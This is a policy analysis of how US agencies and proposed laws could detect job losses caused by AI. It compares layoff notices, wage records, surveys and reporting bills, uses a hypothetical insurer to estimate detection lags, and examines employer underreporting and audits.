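The federal Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act covers what businesses tell the Bureau under a pledge of confidentiality. The Bureau may use those answers only for statistics, and a Bureau employee who knowingly reveals a respondent's identity can go to prison. As with the Census survey, an employer can therefore report that AI replaced its clerks without exposing its answer to a plaintiff's lawyer, a tax authority or a reporter. It also gains nothing by exaggerating, since investors will not see its answer.

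The PREPARE Act would extend this protection to data that AI developers and other companies share voluntarily. The data would be exempt from public records requests, and no agency could use them in an antitrust case or to enforce regulations. The Labor Department would have to assess gaps and selection bias in the data it received, and publish statistics at least every six months unless it judged that publishing them would do more harm than good.

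Because responses are confidential, nobody outside the agency can contradict a false answer. Agencies also withhold small counts that might identify a respondent, which affects rare causes most. For the first quarter of 2013, the Bureau did not publish how many mass layoffs employers blamed on automation, but its published totals show that there were between one and three. The broader group that included automation had twelve layoffs, five of which had a published cause. The other seven were spread over five causes with withheld counts, each with at least one layoff. This method works for the whole country, but the published data usually have nothing on a single town.

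### Whether the agencies could do the work

Confidential surveys depend on enough employers replying. Only 10 to 15% of businesses answer the Census survey, whereas in the fourth quarter of 2012, 3.5% of mass layoffs involved an employer that refused the Bureau of Labor Statistics interview outright. The interviewers had an advantage because a state official was asking one employer about one recent event. But that approach costs more per answer. Most statistical agencies have had flat or shrinking budgets, after inflation, for more than a decade, and recent cuts have brought their staff to historic lows, according to a letter published by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank.

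The letter also argues that agencies must build new methods alongside the old ones so that they can check one against the other. This is expensive because the agency pays for both for a time. Census, however, did not run the old and new wordings together when it changed its AI question.

Political pressure could also weaken these statistics. In August 2025 President Trump fired the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a series of disappointing jobs reports, as HR Brew's *Economists call for more DOL data on AI's impact* (2025) recounts. Fewer employers may answer the Bureau's surveys if they doubt its independence, and a later commissioner may hesitate to publish unfavorable figures on AI and jobs.

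Congress has so far encouraged this work more than it has funded it. A statement accompanying the 2026 spending law "encourages" the Bureau to evaluate AI's effect on jobs, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Todd Young. Scott told the House committee that researchers already have an immense amount of data, by which he meant data on the use of AI, which are plentiful. Two months later, Keith Sonderling of the Labor Department said that "the government does not have the data," according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). The two were partly talking about different things, because the department also wants to know what AI will do to jobs.

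Sonderling named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies now sharing data with the department. He said the large technology companies and the Fortune 500 companies most affected by AI have data the government lacks. He described the agreements as covering how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go. Amazon could also report how many warehouse workers it no longer needs to hire because of its robots, but Sonderling did not mention such data.

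## How early each reporting design would detect job loss

What triggers a report determines how early a government can learn of a job loss, and whether it can detect a firm that stops hiring without dismissing anyone. A dismissal triggers a layoff notice, a payday triggers a wage record, and a calendar date triggers the reports required by the two employer-reporting bills. The table compares these systems. The Clarity Act and the Workforce Transparency Act are still bills in Congress, and New York's act awaits the governor's decision.

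| System | What triggers a report | What it counts | Must employers name a cause? | Frequency | Check on answers | Penalty | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State layoff notices that ask about AI | A large layoff or closure | Workers dismissed | Yes; wording differs by state | Each layoff | No routine check | For late or missing notice | Little; states publish many notices |
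| Clarity Act | End of a quarter | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI | Yes, if "substantially due" to AI | Quarterly | None | None | For private companies only |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | End of a year | Workers displaced or hired, changed hours and unfilled posts due to AI | Yes, if due "in full or in part" to AI | Yearly | None | Up to $500 a day for not reporting | No promise; state publishes totals |
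| Mass Layoff Statistics (ended 2013) | Fifty benefit claims against one employer in five weeks | Workers out for over thirty days | Yes, one main reason | Each layoff | Claims confirm the layoff, not the reason | None | Totals only |
| State wage records | Paying any worker | Each worker's pay | No | Quarterly | Benefit claims expose missing pay | State fines | Individual records protected |
| ADP payroll records | Being an ADP client | Workers by age and occupation | No | Monthly | Workers notice wrong pay | None | Firms' names removed |
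| Census business survey | Selection for the sample | AI use; effect on headcount in two supplements | Only in the supplements | Every two weeks | None | None; voluntary | Protected by federal law |
| Workforce Transparency Act | A company's choice | Tasks that people give to AI | No | When a company submits data | None | Court order for willful misstatement | Data can't identify employers |

Only the Clarity Act and New York's act count posts left unfilled because of AI, and neither provides for anyone to check the answers. The wage records have a built-in check but contain nothing about AI.

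Most of the new systems would also start without a baseline, because nobody has collected the same figures for earlier years. By contrast, a company's first submission under the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026) could cover the two years before it joined, and existing wage records go back decades.

### An insurer that stops hiring

Birch Insurance is an invented, publicly traded company with all its offices in New York. It has 400 claims staff, about 25 of whom leave every quarter, and it has always replaced them. In January 2027 it starts using AI to process claims and stops replacing the people who leave. By the end of December it has 300 claims staff and has laid off nobody. Suppose both employer-reporting bills were law by January 2027, with their text unchanged, and Birch answers honestly.

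| Source | First report to a government | First public figure | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff notices | Never | Never | Nothing |
| ADP dashboard, if Birch is a client | None | Late February 2027 | A tiny dip among many thousands of firms |
| Clarity Act | April 30, 2027 | May 30, 2027 | 25 unfilled posts due to AI |
| Wage records | April 30, 2027 | July to September 2027 | Fewer hires in New York's insurance industry, with no cause |
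| New York's act | March 1, 2028 | June 29, 2028 | 100 unfilled posts due to AI |

The Clarity Act would put Birch's first losses into a public total two to four months before the wage records would. New York's summary would come nine to eleven months after the wage records, half a year after the last of the hundred jobs ended. But it would include the cause of the losses, while Birch's first wage report of 2027 would show a state official only that the company had 25 fewer employees than in December.

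The hiring notice that California dropped would have been faster than any of these designs. The March 2026 version of SB 951, described by the California Senate (2026), would have required a company like Birch to report in January, before most of the jobs were gone, provided it admitted that the hiring stop was permanent.

Birch could also avoid the Clarity Act's count without lying. As worded, the U.S. Senate bill requires a company to count a post it has decided not to fill if someone held the post "at any point during the prior quarter". Suppose a claims handler leaves in February and Birch puts off the decision until August. Birch can leave the post out of its July to September report because the post was empty from April to June. No later report would include it either. A company that kept every vacancy "under review" for six months could report zero all year. New York's bill covers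 any position "previously filled", with no time limit, so the same delay would at most push a vacancy into the following year's report.

### Whether layoff notices predict unemployment

Layoff notices would miss Birch, but they do give early warning of layoffs. Krolikowski and Lunsford (2022), in *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, collected about 75,000 WARN notices from 33 states for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. After the number of workers covered by a state's notices rose, new unemployment claims and the unemployment rate rose and employment fell. The link was strongest over two months, which fits the law's requirement of 60 days' notice. Before 2020, almost two-thirds of notices gave workers between 40 and 80 days.

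When the researchers simulated forecasting the national unemployment rate at each point from 2008 to 2019, adding the notices also improved predictions made more than two months ahead. They can count most of a month's notices about two weeks after the month ends, whereas the government's monthly survey of job openings and layoffs takes about two months.

From 2014 to 2019, layoff notices in the researchers' sample affected about 270,000 workers a year, roughly 1.5% of the approximately 17 million whom private employers laid off or discharged annually. Such a small share can still track the rest if covered and uncovered firms cut jobs at about the same time, as they do in a recession. AI may not produce that pattern, because firms adopt it at different times and may shrink without layoffs. The notices' forecasting record is therefore weak evidence of how well they would track AI displacement.

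A single company can also distort the count. On January 1, 2003, United Airlines filed two notices covering almost 20,000 workers around Chicago, about as many as all the notices in the sample covered in an average month of the late 2010s. Notices also give no lead time when employers don't foresee the layoffs, and in 2020 and 2021 most employers filed on about the day the layoffs began. Notices of layoffs due to AI should come earlier, since a company normally plans for months before it hands work to new software.

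Many large layoffs produce no notice at all. GAO (2003), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 8,350 mass layoffs and plant closures from 2001 and found that only 24% appeared to fall under the WARN Act. The law covered 82% of the closures but only 13% of the mass layoffs, mainly because many layoffs fell short of a third of the workforce. Employers gave notice in about a third of the cases that the law did cover, and in only about a quarter of the covered mass layoffs:

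mass layoffs with a notice = 0.13 × 0.25 = about 3%

That 3% is the more relevant figure for AI, which is more likely to shrink a department than to close a site. An earlier review, GAO (1993), found that even among layoffs of 250 or more workers in 1990, about a quarter were exempt for the same reason. These figures are old, but Krolikowski and Lunsford's data also suggest low coverage. They estimate that notices covered about 10% of the workers in mass layoffs and closures combined, even though closures are better covered.

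Some employers are unsure what the law requires, and GAO warned that a lack of clear guidance could defeat the purpose of advance notice. Krolikowski and Lunsford found that some employers also file when they don't have to. About 40% of the employers that filed expected to lay off fewer than fifty people, partly because some states have lower thresholds and partly because employers were confused. If employers misjudge a rule based on headcount, they will probably disagree even more about whether AI was a "substantial" cause.

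### How long a statistical signal takes

Payroll records could reveal a pattern like Birch's across many firms without anyone asking about AI, but only once the gap is large enough to stand out from chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, over 43 months, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 17.9 points behind employment in the least exposed fifth. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays by chance, was 3.6 points. By convention, researchers treat a gap as real once it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

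gap needed = 1.96 × 3.6 = 7.1 points

speed = 17.9 ÷ 43 = 0.42 points a month

time needed = 7.1 ÷ 0.42 = about 17 months

If the same kind of gap began to open in January 2027, it would stand out in about June 2028, the month New York's summary would appear. By then the Labor Department would have published five quarterly totals under the Clarity Act.

The calculation simplifies by assuming that the gap widens at a steady pace and that the standard error is as large after 17 months as after 43. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, because occupations drift apart by chance over time, so the standard error should be smaller early on. If the standard error grew with the square root of time, the gap would be detectable after about seven months.

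After 17 months, the gap would on average only just reach the threshold, so random variation would hide it half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which takes 24 months. Checking the data every month also makes a false alarm more likely, and a stricter threshold to prevent that would add further delay.

Ruling out other explanations takes longest. When the researchers controlled for interest rates, remote work and education together, the gap shrank to 8.0 points and the standard error rose to 5.7. By the same calculation, detection would take 60 months. Some of the controls may remove part of AI's effect, so 60 months is closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

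An alarm that goes off when the gap starts widening faster might not have gone off yet, because the gap was widening at about the same pace before ChatGPT.

Covering every employer would remove only part of the error, because the rest comes from real differences among the roughly 600 occupations in the comparison. The speed of displacement matters more: if it doubled, detection time would fall from 17 months to eight or nine. Statistical monitoring therefore works best for rapid displacement, which governments fear most, and worst for a slow decline.

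### Asking for causes or for facts

A government could require employers to say which job losses AI caused, as both reporting bills do. Or it could require only facts, such as headcount, hires and separations in each occupation, and leave analysts to work out the causes.

The best argument for asking employers about causes is that they have information nobody else has. Birch's managers know why they stopped hiring, and nobody can learn that from headcounts. The reason also affects what the government should do. If customers left, the jobs may come back with the next contract, and benefits may be enough to support people until then, but if software does the work, a claims handler probably needs a different occupation. An honest answer also arrives in four months instead of 17.

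Employers have left the automation checkbox on New York's layoff notices empty, which gives little reason to expect honest answers. Even honest answers would miss jobs lost to a competitor's AI, and their meaning would change whenever legislators reworded the question, whereas a headcount means the same thing every year.

Facts about employment have a better record as early warning than employers' reasons for cutting jobs. The dates and worker counts in WARN notices were enough to improve unemployment forecasts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal data for studying AI's effects as frequent records of every job in the economy, with each worker's age and occupation, and don't include employers' reasons in that description.

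The government also doesn't need to know why jobs disappeared before it helps people. If claims jobs in Rochester fall by a quarter and don't recover, the people who used to get those jobs need training or income whether the cause is AI, a merger or a contractor abroad. The cause matters more for predicting which occupation will lose jobs next. A fact-only system would be slow at that, as the 17-month estimate suggests, and it could mistake an ordinary slump for job loss caused by AI.

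A third option is to ask employers for facts about the AI itself. The hiring notice that California dropped would have done this in part. As the California Legislature described it, employers would have had to report the job functions involved, the type of AI system, the company that developed, sold or leased it, and whether they had created other jobs as a result. An auditor could check most of this against an invoice. Birch could argue for years about whether AI "substantially" caused its vacancies, but it could hardly deny buying claims software in January 2027.

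With the purchase date and the headcount, analysts could compare insurers that bought such software with insurers that didn't. Adopters would still differ from other firms in other ways, but analysts could use data from many firms to estimate what headcount would have been without the software, instead of asking each manager to guess. This seems the best of the three options, because employers would report only things they know and others can verify.

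### Gaming, burden and audits

Federal law has long required employers to record workplace injuries, which are much easier to identify than jobs lost to AI. Even so, in 2018 the Labor Department's inspector general cited estimates that employers fail to report half or more of severe injuries.

A 2009 GAO review of injury records found that both employers and workers had reasons to underreport injuries. Employers worried about higher workers' compensation costs and losing contracts to firms with better safety records. Workers feared discipline or losing bonuses tied to low injury rates. An employer reporting AI displacement would have similar reasons to leave cases out, and fewer people could expose the omissions, since an applicant whom Birch never hired can't contradict a false record the way an injured worker can.

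The same review showed how thin the checking was. Each year the Occupational Safety and Health Administration audited the records of about 250 of some 130,000 worksites in high-hazard industries, or one in 520. Inspectors did not always have to interview workers, and the audits came about two years after the injuries. If an audit always led to a $10,000 fine for a false record, the expected cost of cheating at that rate would be

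10,000 × (250 ÷ 130,000) = about $19 a year.

New York's act and the Clarity Act set no specific penalty for a false figure, so under their own terms a firm would expect to pay nothing for reporting one.

Audits deter more when the auditor knows where to look, which is another advantage of facts that a state can match with records it already has. Injury auditors lack this guide because an unrecorded injury may leave no trace outside the workplace. The loss of a claims handler, by contrast, shows up in wage records. If those records included occupations, the state could use a computer to flag insurers that had stopped replacing claims staff and question only those.

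This would also reduce the burden on employers. The injury rules exempt employers with ten or fewer workers and many low-hazard industries from routine record-keeping, whereas New York's act would exempt no covered business, even one whose staffing had not changed. Suppose 100 of a state's 1,000 insurers stopped replacing claims staff in some quarter. Questioning only those 100 would leave the other 900 with no extra paperwork except adding an occupation to each line of the wage report.

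The state could ask sooner if it accepted more false alarms. If it asked after one quarter without replacements, it would contact Birch in May 2027, when about forty jobs had gone. Waiting for a second quarter would screen out many short hiring freezes caused by tight budgets, but it would delay the question until August, when Birch had lost about sixty jobs.

Employers could game this system too. If the rule flagged only firms with no hires, Birch could avoid being flagged by hiring one claims handler a quarter, so the rule should compare hires with separations. A company could also move the work to a staffing agency or contractors, so the follow-up question would have to cover who or what now does the work and when that began.
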